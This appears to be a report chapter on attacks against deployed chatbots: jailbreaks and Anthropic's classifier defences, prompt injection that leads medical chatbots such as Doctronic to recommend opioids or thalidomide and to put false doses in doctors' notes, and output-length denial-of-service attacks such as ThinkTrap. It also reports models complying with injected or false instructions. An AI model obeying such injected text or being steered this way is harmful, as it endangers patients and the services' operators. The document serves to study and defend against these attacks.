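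The developers then use the examples to train an input classifier and an output classifier, each adapted from a language model. The output classifier can catch attacks that the input classifier missed, since a harmful answer is often easier to recognise than a cleverly worded request. An attacker could respond by asking for the answer in code, so the developers also train the input classifier to block requests that set up a code.

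GOV.UK Chat holds back each answer until its check is complete. Anthropic's output classifier instead gives a new score after every token, estimating whether the whole answer will be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Users don't have to wait for a long answer to be finished, but they may already have seen the beginning of a blocked one. In the first large test, a programming error in the software around the classifier let up to 128 further tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

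### What happened when people attacked the classifiers

For that first test, Anthropic invited 405 people to break a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated. Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours on it, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. Each participant had to obtain answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

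None of the 113 reports that participants submitted answered all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The best reports often relied on exploiting the automatic grading instead of the classifiers. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others obtained very long answers that earned marks because of their length.

However, the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. No company could run a general chatbot that refused so much. The test showed that a very strict filter can withstand many skilled people, which is less impressive than a reader might expect from the number of hours they spent.

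Anthropic then built a more practical version of the classifiers, covering chemical weapons, and tested it with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. These succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's own summary, reports that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase for questions about chemistry, which would matter more to a university than to a tax office.

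The 86% figure depends heavily on the choice of prompts. On a sample of prompts from the human test, Claude without classifiers gave a harmful answer only 14% of the time. Sharma and colleagues think this is because participants had changed the meaning of many questions to get past the classifiers. Adding the prototype's input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The classifiers greatly reduced harmful answers on both sets of prompts, but neither 86% nor 14% is the general success rate of jailbreaks.

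In February 2025, Anthropic opened a week-long public challenge to get a model protected by its classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

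The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer contained enough detail, while a real attacker without expertise would struggle to tell a correct answer from a wrong one. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it could normally have investigated users who kept triggering them and retrained the classifiers against a new attack. But a government or a criminal group could spend far longer than a week on an attack.

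The software blogger Simon Willison objected to the requirement in Anthropic's first test that a jailbreak work on all the questions, because one that worked on only some would still have shown a worrying gap. Anthropic argues that the stricter goal is appropriate because making such a weapon takes many steps, and a person without expertise needs reliable help with nearly all of them. If each of ten steps had an independent 60% chance of drawing a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten would be about 0.6%. The steps are not independent, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, and someone with partial expertise may need help with only one or two of them.

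Their argument is reasonable for weapons but doesn't apply to most of what an institution wants to protect. If a hospital's chatbot reveals one patient's record, the harm is done, whether or not the same technique would reveal another patient's.

### Sending only suspicious traffic to the costly check

Further attacks exposed a weakness in checking questions and answers separately. An attacker could scatter pieces of a forbidden question through a long, innocent document and ask the model to put them together, so that the input classifier did not flag them. The attacker could also ask for an answer in code words. In the benefits office, a user might get the lasagne recipe written as advice on completing a form, with "page" meaning "pasta sheet", and the output classifier would treat it as advice about forms.

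Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool than the old pair of classifiers, but it used 50% more compute. They offset this by putting a check that needs less compute in front of it.

In this two-stage design, a small classifier screens every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier. Many false positives are acceptable at the first stage because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal. False negatives are more serious because the larger classifier never checks exchanges that the small one classifies as safe. The developers therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

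Suppose running the larger classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute. The small classifier in the first version used about a third as much and passed about 10% of traffic to the larger one, so the total was roughly 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The small classifier accounted for more than three-quarters of that.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe that uses the protected model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes a token. The probe multiplies these numbers by weights learned in training and adds up the results, and a high total suggests harmful content. The model computes the activations anyway, so the weighted sum is the only extra work. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small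 separate classifier.

If the first stage uses almost no compute and passes 5.5% of traffic to the second, the total falls to about 0.055 units, an eighth of the earlier figure. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the system combines the probe's score with the larger classifier's. This works better than using either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

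| Design | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
| Two stages, small classifier first | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
| Two stages, probe first | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

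The final design's refusal and traffic figures come from a month of real use of Claude Sonnet 4.5, beginning in December 2025. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the computation needed to serve Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version. A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million queries.

The reduction in compute is large and well supported, but the other improvements are less certain. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, measured against the 0.38% from 2025. But the older design in the table, with newly trained classifiers, refused only 0.073% of queries. The final design refuses about a third fewer queries than that, but slightly more than the two designs before it.

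The evidence that the final design is harder to break is based on very few vulnerabilities. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries, compared with about four expected at the older design's rate. If each query were an independent trial, testers would find one or none about 12% of the time even if the final design were no harder to break. They also found no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, which is encouraging, but that is less than half the time spent on the 2025 prototype.

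### Limits of the classifiers

Nearly all the figures for Constitutional Classifiers come from Anthropic, which designed the system, recruited the testers and wrote the grading rules. The company has published failures as well as successes and has let outsiders attack the system. In 2025, researchers from the US and British governments found a universal jailbreak serious enough that Anthropic rebuilt its safeguards instead of patching them, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*. Cunningham and colleagues disclose that expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design with the small classifier, but only after substantial effort.

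Britain's AI Security Institute says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. It also found that discovering one for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert time on one model as on another released six months earlier. That is real progress, since many would-be attackers have neither the skill nor the patience for such work. But once an expert has found a universal jailbreak, other people may be able to copy it in minutes.

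Most of the 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) do not get past current production classifiers, but the paper acknowledges that automated search can defeat such classifiers. Jailbreaks can also make a model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, two attacks that broke up and disguised the text cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74% to 32% and 49%. This variation concerned Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers can develop new jailbreaks that reduce capability less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* found that the loss also shrinks as models improve, and that Claude Opus 4.6 lost very little under nearly all the attacks when allowed its longest reasoning. Developers therefore can't assume that a successful attacker will get poor answers.

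The classifiers also cover only the subjects in their constitutions. The published tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but most of the harms an institution faces involve other subjects. In Franco's study, Fable 5 was the strongest of the three Claude models overall but the weakest on misinformation. A model that is very hard to jailbreak on nerve agents can still be fairly easy to jailbreak on medicines, benefits or banking.

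An institution could use the same method for its own subjects by writing rules, generating examples and training a small classifier to screen traffic for a larger one. It usually couldn't use a probe, though, which is the part of Anthropic's system that needs the least compute. A probe needs the model's activations, which an institution can read if it runs an open model on its own servers but generally not if it rents a model through an API. A hospital that rents its model would have to pay for a separate classifier to screen every message, and someone there would have to decide which medical answers the classifier should block.

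## Medical chatbots manipulated into unsafe advice

A classifier trained to block questions about nerve agents will correctly allow a pregnant woman's question about nausea, but if someone has manipulated the chatbot, its answer could injure her or her baby. She might have manipulated it herself, or a third party might have altered its input. A clinician may also receive a manipulated summary and act on it without seeing the conversation. These cases differ in who is at risk and who could notice the problem.

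### Hidden instructions in simulated consultations

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025), published in *JAMA Network Open*, tested whether a third party could use hidden instructions to manipulate a model's medical advice. The study used simulated patients and three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Each model went through each of 12 clinical scenarios three times with hidden instructions and three times without, for a total of 108 attacked conversations and 108 controls.

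Each conversation moved from a complaint, through an assessment, to a request for treatment. In the attacked conversations, a program added hidden instructions to that request. Some instructions used the patient's details to make an unsuitable product sound reasonable. For the most dangerous drugs, the instructions included invented research reviews or guidelines attributed to reputable sources. Lee and colleagues then checked whether the model's main recommendation was unsafe, and checked again after the patient asked about safety.

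| Harmful recommendation | Attacked conversations that produced it | Still present at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Red ginseng, for conditions including diabetes, cancer and rectal bleeding | 45 of 45 | 41 of 45 |
| Oxycodone, an addictive opioid, for cough, headache or dental pain | 33 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| Meperidine, another opioid, for a patient taking a monoamine oxidase inhibitor | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
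| Thalidomide, or methotrexate with ginseng, in pregnancy | 15 of 18 | 11 of 18 |

The attacks succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations, or 94%. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini gave the harmful recommendation every time. Claude gave it in 30 of 36 conversations and refused to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, all three times. The models made unsafe recommendations in four of 108 control conversations, or one by another count in the paper. For the most harmful scenarios, the paper reports 33 successes out of 36, but its list of scenarios implies 42 out of 45; both rates are above 90%.

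Red ginseng may be the easiest product in the table to hurt someone with, even though it is the least alarming, because anyone can buy it. A patient who takes it instead of seeing a doctor about bleeding may never talk to anyone who could object, whereas a patient who asks for thalidomide or oxycodone still needs a prescriber and a pharmacist, either of whom could refuse.

In October 2025, Lee and colleagues tried the thalidomide scenario on three larger models. This time, code in the patient's browser added the instructions to the first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide in all five runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four, while none did in the controls. The larger models were clearly vulnerable, but five runs each are too few to give a precise rate. Newer models may behave differently.

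The browser attack also assumes a powerful attacker. Malicious code that can rewrite a patient's messages can often rewrite the answers on her screen too, which makes manipulating the model unnecessary. Planting instructions in a web page or a medical record would be more practical, because the attacker would not have to compromise the patient's device. Lee and colleagues cite demonstrations of such attacks in other settings but did not test them on medical advice.

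A third party could also tamper with a model before any patient uses it. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), from the US government patient-safety service AHRQ PSNet, summarises an experiment in which researchers planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. Even a small amount could produce a harmful model. Every patient who used that model would be at risk, and a clinician who read one bad answer would be unlikely to find the cause.

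### Bad advice without an attacker

Chatbots also give bad medical advice when nobody is attacking them. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes a 2025 audit of five popular chatbots in which the auditors worded some questions to steer the models towards misinformation. Patients who have read misinformation may well ask similar questions.

In another test, researchers asked models to tell people to avoid Tylenol because of new side effects and take acetaminophen instead, although the two are the same drug. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* reports that GPT models complied with such requests every time and the most resistant model 42% of the time. The models had already matched the drug names correctly, so they had the information they needed to refuse.

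These results make the attacks look less exceptional, but an attacker can choose which mistake the model makes. The models Lee and colleagues tested rarely made the dangerous recommendations on their own, but nearly always made them when given hidden instructions to do so.

A short warning in the prompt can reduce accidental errors. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, created fictional cases that each contained one invented disease, symptom or test. Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) gives error rates of up to 83% without safeguards. A one-line warning cut the errors sharply, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. Such a warning would probably work less well against an attacker, whose instructions reach the model through the same channel and can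 contradict it.

### Mindgard's tests of Doctronic

Some patients may attack a chatbot themselves to get the answer they want. In January 2026, the British security company Mindgard tested such attacks on Doctronic, a medical chatbot from a New York start-up of the same name. The company had just begun a pilot in Utah that uses AI to renew prescriptions. Mindgard sells security testing for AI systems, so it benefits from finding problems, but it published much of the text it used, which makes its account easier to check.

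According to Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)*, testers got the chatbot to disclose about sixty pages of internal instructions and then to add false announcements from official-sounding bodies to them. The announcements were dated after the model's training data ended in June 2024. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, says in MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026) that the model could not truly verify such information. Ignoring anything new would not be a good solution, since real medical guidance changes too.

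The chatbot then repeated a false claim that regulators had suspended Covid vaccines. It also recommended methamphetamine for social withdrawal and gave instructions for making it, though Mindgard says it lacks the expertise to judge their accuracy. A content filter shut down some harmful conversations, but users could reopen them and continue.

The user is the person most at risk from this kind of attack. He knows that the announcement is false, but someone with an addiction might follow the advice anyway. A clinician is unlikely to intervene, because the free chat is anonymous by default and a doctor becomes involved only if the user asks for a visit. Mindgard points out that someone could also prepare such a conversation for another member of the household, who would have no reason to distrust the answers.

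### A false recommendation in a doctor's notes

Doctronic also offers video visits with physicians. Before a visit, the chatbot writes the doctor a clinical note with an assessment and a suggested plan. Mindgard's testers used a false bulletin to triple the standard dose of OxyContin, a brand of oxycodone, in the chatbot's guidance. They then posed as a patient with back pain who wanted only the standard dose. The chatbot put the tripled dose in the note.

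A doctor would probably be suspicious of a patient who demanded three times the usual dose, but in the note the dose looked like the chatbot's own recommendation. The doctor could not easily tell that the patient had supplied the guideline it was based on. Doctronic says its treatment plans match those of clinicians in 99.2% of cases, which might make a busy doctor less likely to question one. That figure comes from 500 urgent-care consultations, not a test with falsified guidelines.

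The doctor is the main human check here. She can question the patient, look up the normal dose and refuse to prescribe a higher one. If she misses the error, the patient could overdose or pass the extra tablets to someone else. Mindgard did not go through with a consultation, so its tests don't show how often a doctor would catch the problem.

Doctronic also stored the note and added it to the model's instructions in the patient's later conversations, so a false guideline could reappear in a new chat as part of the patient's medical history. Genetic Literacy Project's *AI medical advice* (2026) describes a related study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, in which researchers analysed more than a million prompts across nine models and found that the models could repeat false claims in realistic hospital notes. If a hospital uses models both to write its notes and to summarise them, one false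 entry could pass through several documents, and a clinician might mistake the repetition for confirmation.

### What the renewal system could actually do

Doctronic and Utah replied that Mindgard had tested the public chatbot, not the system that renews prescriptions. The state's contract with Doctronic, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), allows the company only to renew existing prescriptions, for 30, 60 or 90 days. Patients must prove their identity and photograph an old label or pill bottle. The software then checks the prescription against Surescripts' records of the drugs that pharmacies have dispensed.

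The system can renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances (including OxyContin), injectables, and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. A physician must approve every renewal during the pilot's first phase.

If these limits work as described, a chatbot that says it will prescribe a triple dose of OxyContin still can't issue the prescription. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told MedCity News that a researcher might convince the chatbot to say it would change a prescription, "but it's not actually doing it". This is a good argument for letting ordinary software, rather than the model, control drugs and doses. However, the description comes from the company, and Mindgard did not test the system it describes. Garraghan replied that Mindgard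 could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed.

Pavelle also stressed that the unsafe text came from a single session and did not affect other users. Mindgard agrees that the underlying model did not change, but the stored note could carry the effects into the same user's later sessions.

The state's status page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, acknowledges the tests and says that the pilot's guardrails substantially limit the likelihood of harm to "typical users". This only partly answers Mindgard, because an attacker is not a typical user. The page also says that hard stops prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances, which is more relevant to the OxyContin test. The Next Web (2026) accepts the distinction between the two systems but questions whether a 12-month trial, run by a commerce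 department that is supposed to encourage AI innovation, is the right way to settle the safety question.

A patient could still mislead the renewal system without a jailbreak by hiding a side effect or a pregnancy. The state acknowledges in its memorandum that Surescripts does not reliably contain laboratory results and may show a prescription as active after a doctor has stopped the drug. The patient would be the one harmed, and the reviewing physician might not have the record that would reveal the problem.

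The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot immediately, arguing that every refill needs clinical reassessment. The state kept the pilot running. In its memorandum, the state observes that ordinary clinics often approve refills with little individual review, so a fair comparison would not assume that doctors always check carefully.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended for ordinary requests. These physicians work for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the physicians based their judgement on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient or a third party had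 manipulated that information, a careful physician might still agree with the recommendation.

There are few documented injuries from deliberate attacks on medical chatbots. Lee and colleagues used simulated patients, and Mindgard requested no prescriptions. About three months into the pilot, Utah's AI office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary use, but a patient harmed by hidden instructions might never learn of the interference.

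### Reducing the human check

Doctronic's renewal system was still in its first phase in August 2026. In the second phase, the company plans to check only 10% of cases. Utah has also approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician will approve each prescription in advance until the system has served 100 patients. It will then prescribe for another 400 on its own, and a physician will review its decisions every week. After that, a physician will check at least 10% of them once a month.

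Reviewing a random 10% of prescriptions is much better at finding a repeated fault than a single manipulated prescription, which would have a 90% chance of escaping review. If the same attack produced 20 prescriptions, the sample would have about an 88% chance of including at least one. The reviewer would still have to recognise the problem, and by then the patient might already have taken the drug.

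The consequences of a late check depend on the drug. Nolla's products are most likely to cause redness, dryness or peeling, but Doctronic's list has included blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding. In May, Utah's AI office proposed that Doctronic ask about signs of bleeding before each renewal of these drugs and refer any worrying answer to a physician. This could catch a problem before the patient gets more of the drug, if the patient answers truthfully and nobody alters the answers before they reach the system.

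## Long outputs at a low request rate: the ThinkTrap attack

Jailbreaks and prompt injections change what a chatbot tells people. An attacker can also leave the content harmless and make the model write so much that other users have to wait. Researchers have been finding short inputs that do this since 2020. In February 2026, Li and colleagues presented ThinkTrap, a method that requires no information about a model except the length of its answers.

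### Sponge examples

Two inputs of the same length can need very different amounts of computation. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) pointed out that engineers design hardware and software for the typical input, so an attacker can look for the worst one. They called such worst-case inputs sponge examples because of the energy and time these inputs soak up.

Spelling was one cause of the difference. The software that splits text into tokens uses few tokens for familiar words and many for unfamiliar ones. "Athazagoraphobia" takes four tokens, but one typing error raises that to seven. Output length was another cause, since a translation model makes more passes when it writes a longer translation.

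To find sponge examples, a program began with random inputs, timed the model's response to each, kept the tenth that took longest, and recombined and altered those to make the next batch. The program needed only response times, so it also worked on services whose models the attacker could not inspect. On Microsoft's Azure translation service, 50-character inputs raised the response time from about 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds, and some translations were thousands of characters long.

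That 6,000-fold increase is so large partly because the starting time was so short. On models that Shumailov and colleagues ran on their own hardware, the increases reached about 30-fold. They also assumed that the service had no rate limit, and they sent Azure about 200,000 queries, which would take two weeks at ten requests a minute.

Sponge examples were less reliable against chatbots than against the older translation models. In *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain that chatbots have a different internal structure and cope better with odd spellings. In their tests on a conversational model called Samantha, answers to sponge examples averaged 285 tokens, compared with 314 for ordinary prompts. On another model, Alpaca, sponge examples still raised the average from 179 tokens to 834.

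### Keeping a model from ending its answer

A language model ends its answer by producing a special end token. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including the end token, and the software picks one. If the end token stays improbable, the answer continues until it reaches the server's maximum length.

An attacker who can read the model's parameters can search for a prompt that has this effect. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) reported a prompt that raised the average answer of a LLaMA-2 chat model from 128 tokens to 6,019. The prompt worked indirectly, by making the model likely to start repeating a phrase. Engorgio, a program by Dong and colleagues, directly lowers the end token's probability at every position in the text, using the same kind of gradient calculation as GCG. It also favours text to which the model assigns a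 high probability, which makes the model less likely to drift away from the long answer.

Dong and colleagues tested Engorgio on 13 open models, mostly with prompts of 32 tokens. Samantha's average answer rose from 314 tokens to 3,952, and 95% of its answers hit the 4,096-token maximum. The attack was less effective on other models, and at higher temperatures, which make a model's word choice more random. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.7 reduced the share of one model's answers that hit the maximum from 98% to 33%.

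Dong and colleagues also tested the attack on a cloud server they had rented. One attacker among ten users, or five among a hundred, significantly increased waiting times. Ordinary users' requests spent much longer in the queue, but once the server started processing them, they took no longer than usual.

### AutoDoS, which needs no access to the parameters

Providers of closed models do not publish their parameters, so attackers needed another method. In 2024, asking for a long answer did not work very well. *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024) tested seven models with five kinds of plain instruction, including requests to count or to write a long article. Average answer lengths stayed under 2,000 tokens because most of the models refused or could not write as much as requested.

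In *Crabs*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) got much longer answers with AutoDoS, a program that uses GPT-4o to expand one question into a tree of sub-questions, so that a complete answer has to be very long. Like PAIR, it rewrites the surrounding instructions after each attempt. It bases the changes on which sub-questions the target model left out. The prompt also understates how long the answer will be, because some models cut their answers short when a request obviously demands an enormous one. The finished prompt reads like a very thorough set of exam questions, so a filter that looks for garbled text is unlikely to catch it.

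AutoDoS made GPT-4o produce its maximum output of 16,384 tokens and several other models produce theirs of 8,192. Prompts developed on one model usually worked on others, but some failed. One developed on a small Llama model got only ten tokens out of GPT-4o-mini. In a simulation, eight simultaneous AutoDoS requests crashed the server, while 64 ordinary requests used about 45% of its memory.

The abstract's claim of a 250-fold increase in delay comes from the worst-affected model, Ministral. The least affected, Gemma, slowed about 20-fold. Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of detecting ThinkTrap but did not test the attack against the defences of a live service.

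### How ThinkTrap searches for a prompt

ThinkTrap searches for far shorter prompts, 20 tokens long in the main tests. A program sends a batch of prompts to the model and scores each by the number of tokens in the answer. It then makes the next batch more like the prompts that got the longest answers.

Searching over words directly is difficult because changing one word can abruptly turn a long answer into a short one, so it is hard to measure whether the search is getting closer. Li and colleagues therefore have the program adjust embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent tokens. Related tokens have similar embeddings. The program then finds the real tokens whose embeddings are nearest to the adjusted numbers and sends those tokens as the prompt. A closed model's embeddings are unavailable, but those of a public model are similar enough to use instead.

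A 100-token prompt for a large Llama model involves about 400,000 numbers, which is still far too many to adjust separately. ThinkTrap adjusts only a small set and calculates the rest from it with a fixed formula. This rules out many possible prompts, but without it the search would need an impractically large number of queries.

### The test on eight models

In June and July 2025, Li and colleagues tried ThinkTrap on eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, the small open model Llama 3.2 and a model they call GPT-o4. They limited each answer to 4,096 tokens to save computing power. For four of the models, including Gemini and DeepSeek R1, a search that used 10,000 tokens of output found a prompt whose answer reached this limit. For the other four, the search needed up to 100,000 tokens.

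Li and colleagues put the cost of the searches, at the prices of the time, at about $0.02 for DeepSeek R1, $0.10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and $0.44 for GPT-o4. The cheapest searches took a few minutes, and the rest took less than an hour.

The researchers compared ThinkTrap with sponge examples, a word-substitution method, and difficult open-ended questions with and without a request for a longer answer. ThinkTrap produced the longest answers at every budget on seven of the models. On Llama 3.2, sponge examples did better when the budget was very small. ThinkTrap also worked on Llama 3.2 even though that model has no separate reasoning stage, so it does not depend on one, unlike attacks designed to prolong a model's reasoning.

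The 10,000-token searches succeeded surprisingly quickly, given that this budget covers two answers of 4,096 tokens and a handful of short ones, which gives the program very little to learn from. Some of these models probably give very long answers to many strange prompts, even unoptimised ones. A reasoning model may also need more than 4,096 tokens for a legitimate mathematics problem. The test therefore shows that very long answers were easy to obtain with a small token budget, but not that they harmed anyone's service. Li and colleagues deliberately kept their use of commercial services within normal levels and told the providers about the attack in October 2025.

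ThinkTrap failed on older models such as Llama 2, apparently because they could not write long enough answers. Developers have since trained models to write at length, which users want but which also makes this kind of attack easier.

Most ThinkTrap prompts worked only on closely related models. Li and colleagues tested prompts developed for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on answers from DeepSeek R1. On other Llama models, these prompts drew answers of fewer than 800 tokens, as they mostly did on unrelated models such as Gemini 2.0. The prompts worked much better on models from other families trained on the same DeepSeek answers, which suggests that this later training, not the underlying model, creates the weakness.

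An attacker would therefore usually have to search against the specific model an institution uses, or against a private copy if the model is open.

### Four graphics cards at ten requests a minute

Li and colleagues set up their own server to test the effect of long answers on other users. It ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on four Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti consumer cards. They raised the maximum answer length to 32,768 tokens and sent 100 prepared prompts at ten a minute, which a typical rate limit would allow a single user.

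Each prompt kept the server busy for about four minutes. The average number of unfinished requests on a server equals their arrival rate times the time each one takes. If ten requests arrive each minute and each takes four minutes, an average of 40 are unfinished. If each took five seconds, there would usually be one or none. The server also slows down as requests accumulate, so each one takes longer and the number keeps rising.

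The KV caches of these requests gradually filled the memory. At the start of the test, no card used more than 4 gigabytes. After about 80 prompts, or eight minutes, the busiest card was using 8 gigabytes, and the software needed most of the rest. Many requests then failed or timed out. The server kept answering some requests very slowly until its memory filled up again.

Li and colleagues say that ThinkTrap can cut a service's throughput to 1% of normal and make users wait up to 100 times as long for the first token. It is not entirely clear which machine produced these figures. The paper's introduction mentions a server with 16 Huawei Ascend processors at five requests a minute, but the detailed experiments used the four-card server and another with eight Ascend processors, both at ten requests a minute.

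### What a cap on answer length can do

The obvious remedy is to cap the number of tokens in each answer. Li and colleagues tried three lower caps on the four-card server. The middle column below shows the most tokens the attack could produce per minute, which is each cap multiplied by ten requests.

| Cap on each answer | Most the attack could generate per minute | Effect on the server |
|---|---|---|
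| 32,768 tokens | 327,680 tokens | Memory ran out after about 80 prompts |
| 1,024 tokens | 10,240 tokens | Almost as bad as with the highest cap |
| 256 tokens | 2,560 tokens | Still a significant slowdown |
| 128 tokens | 1,280 tokens | Speed remained stable |

In English, 128 tokens is about 100 words. Within that limit, a benefits chatbot could tell a claimant that she must report her extra hours, but it would have little room to explain the deadline, the exceptions and what happens to her payments. Li and colleagues conclude that a cap low enough to protect the service would make it barely useful.

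That conclusion depends heavily on the speed of their server. A backlog builds when requests require more tokens per minute than the server can generate. This server stayed stable when the attack could require at most 1,280 tokens a minute and slowed down at 2,560, so its total capacity was probably around 20 to 40 tokens a second. The estimate is rough, because a server can slow down before it reaches its limit, but it suggests a very small machine.

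Suppose instead that an institution's server can generate 1,000 tokens a second, or 60,000 a minute. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, an attacker sending ten requests a minute from one account would use about 17% of the server's capacity, and would need about six accounts to fill it. With a cap of 32,768 tokens, one account could demand more than five times what the server can produce. The experiment shows that a cap cannot protect a server with almost no spare capacity, but a moderate cap could still help a server that has more.

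### A larger server and two defences

The software also limits what an institution can conclude from the four-card test. Li and colleagues ran the model with Transformers, a general-purpose library popular in research. Companies that serve many users normally run a dedicated serving engine, which makes better use of memory and batching, and spread the traffic over many machines. The test does not show that ten requests a minute could disable a service the size of ChatGPT or Gemini.

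A second experiment suggests that the attack is not limited to old hardware and research software. Li and colleagues ran a 70-billion-parameter model on eight Ascend 910B processors, each with 64 gigabytes of memory, using the MindIE serving system. They again sent ten requests a minute. The server collapsed after several tens of prompts, even with one of the two defences they tested in place. A hospital or university that runs a large model on a single machine of this kind could plausibly have the same problem.

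However, the server handled requests strictly in order of arrival, which favors an attacker whose requests take a long time. Modern schedulers can reduce the effect on other users. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the serving software instead of the model.

The defence that failed checked each answer for recurring sequences of four tokens and stopped any answer that repeated itself too much. ThinkTrap's answers tended to repeat ideas in different words, so the check missed many of them. Inspecting every answer also slowed the server from the start of the test. Comparing meanings instead of exact words would presumably catch more of these answers, but would need a second model and far more computing.

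The other defence shared the server more fairly. Each request could generate a fixed number of tokens, for example 1,024, before going to the back of the queue, so a long answer no longer held up everyone behind it. This kept the service running when a single user attacked it, but people who needed long answers had to wait through repeated interruptions. Li and colleagues also warn that several attackers acting together could still fill the queue.

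Their account of this defence is inconsistent. They first describe it as pausing a long answer and resuming it later, but in the results they say that the system ends the answer at the limit. A legitimate user would get a late answer in the first case and an incomplete one in the second. The discrepancy also affects the evidence on caps. If the system did end answers at about 1,024 tokens, a cap that hardly helped the four-card server was enough to protect the larger one.

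Li and colleagues ran all the stress tests on private or university-managed servers with the administrators' permission. This was responsible, but the tests don't show how the attack would affect a commercial service with its own monitoring and spare capacity.

### Who pays for the long answers

The search costs of $0.02 to $0.44 cover only finding a prompt. Li and colleagues also describe the attack itself as inexpensive, but that depends on who pays for the answers. A user who sends ten requests a minute and gets 4,096 tokens each time generates about 59 million tokens a day, which would cost about $260 at the $4.40 per million tokens that Li and colleagues list for GPT-o4.

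An attacker with an ordinary pay-per-use account pays that bill himself. He uses up some of the provider's capacity, but he would need a great many accounts to affect a large provider. A free service or a fixed-price subscription doesn't charge him for each use. Li and colleagues note that some companies offered free access to the open models in their tests.

When an institution builds a public chatbot on a provider's API, the institution pays for the usage. One anonymous user can add $260 a day to the office's costs, even though the provider's servers may handle the load easily and claimants may notice no delay. ThinkTrap is therefore mainly a denial-of-wallet attack on this kind of service. A cap of 1,024 tokens would cut the daily cost to about $65, though the same cap barely helped the four-card server.

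### Short prefixes and ordinary instructions

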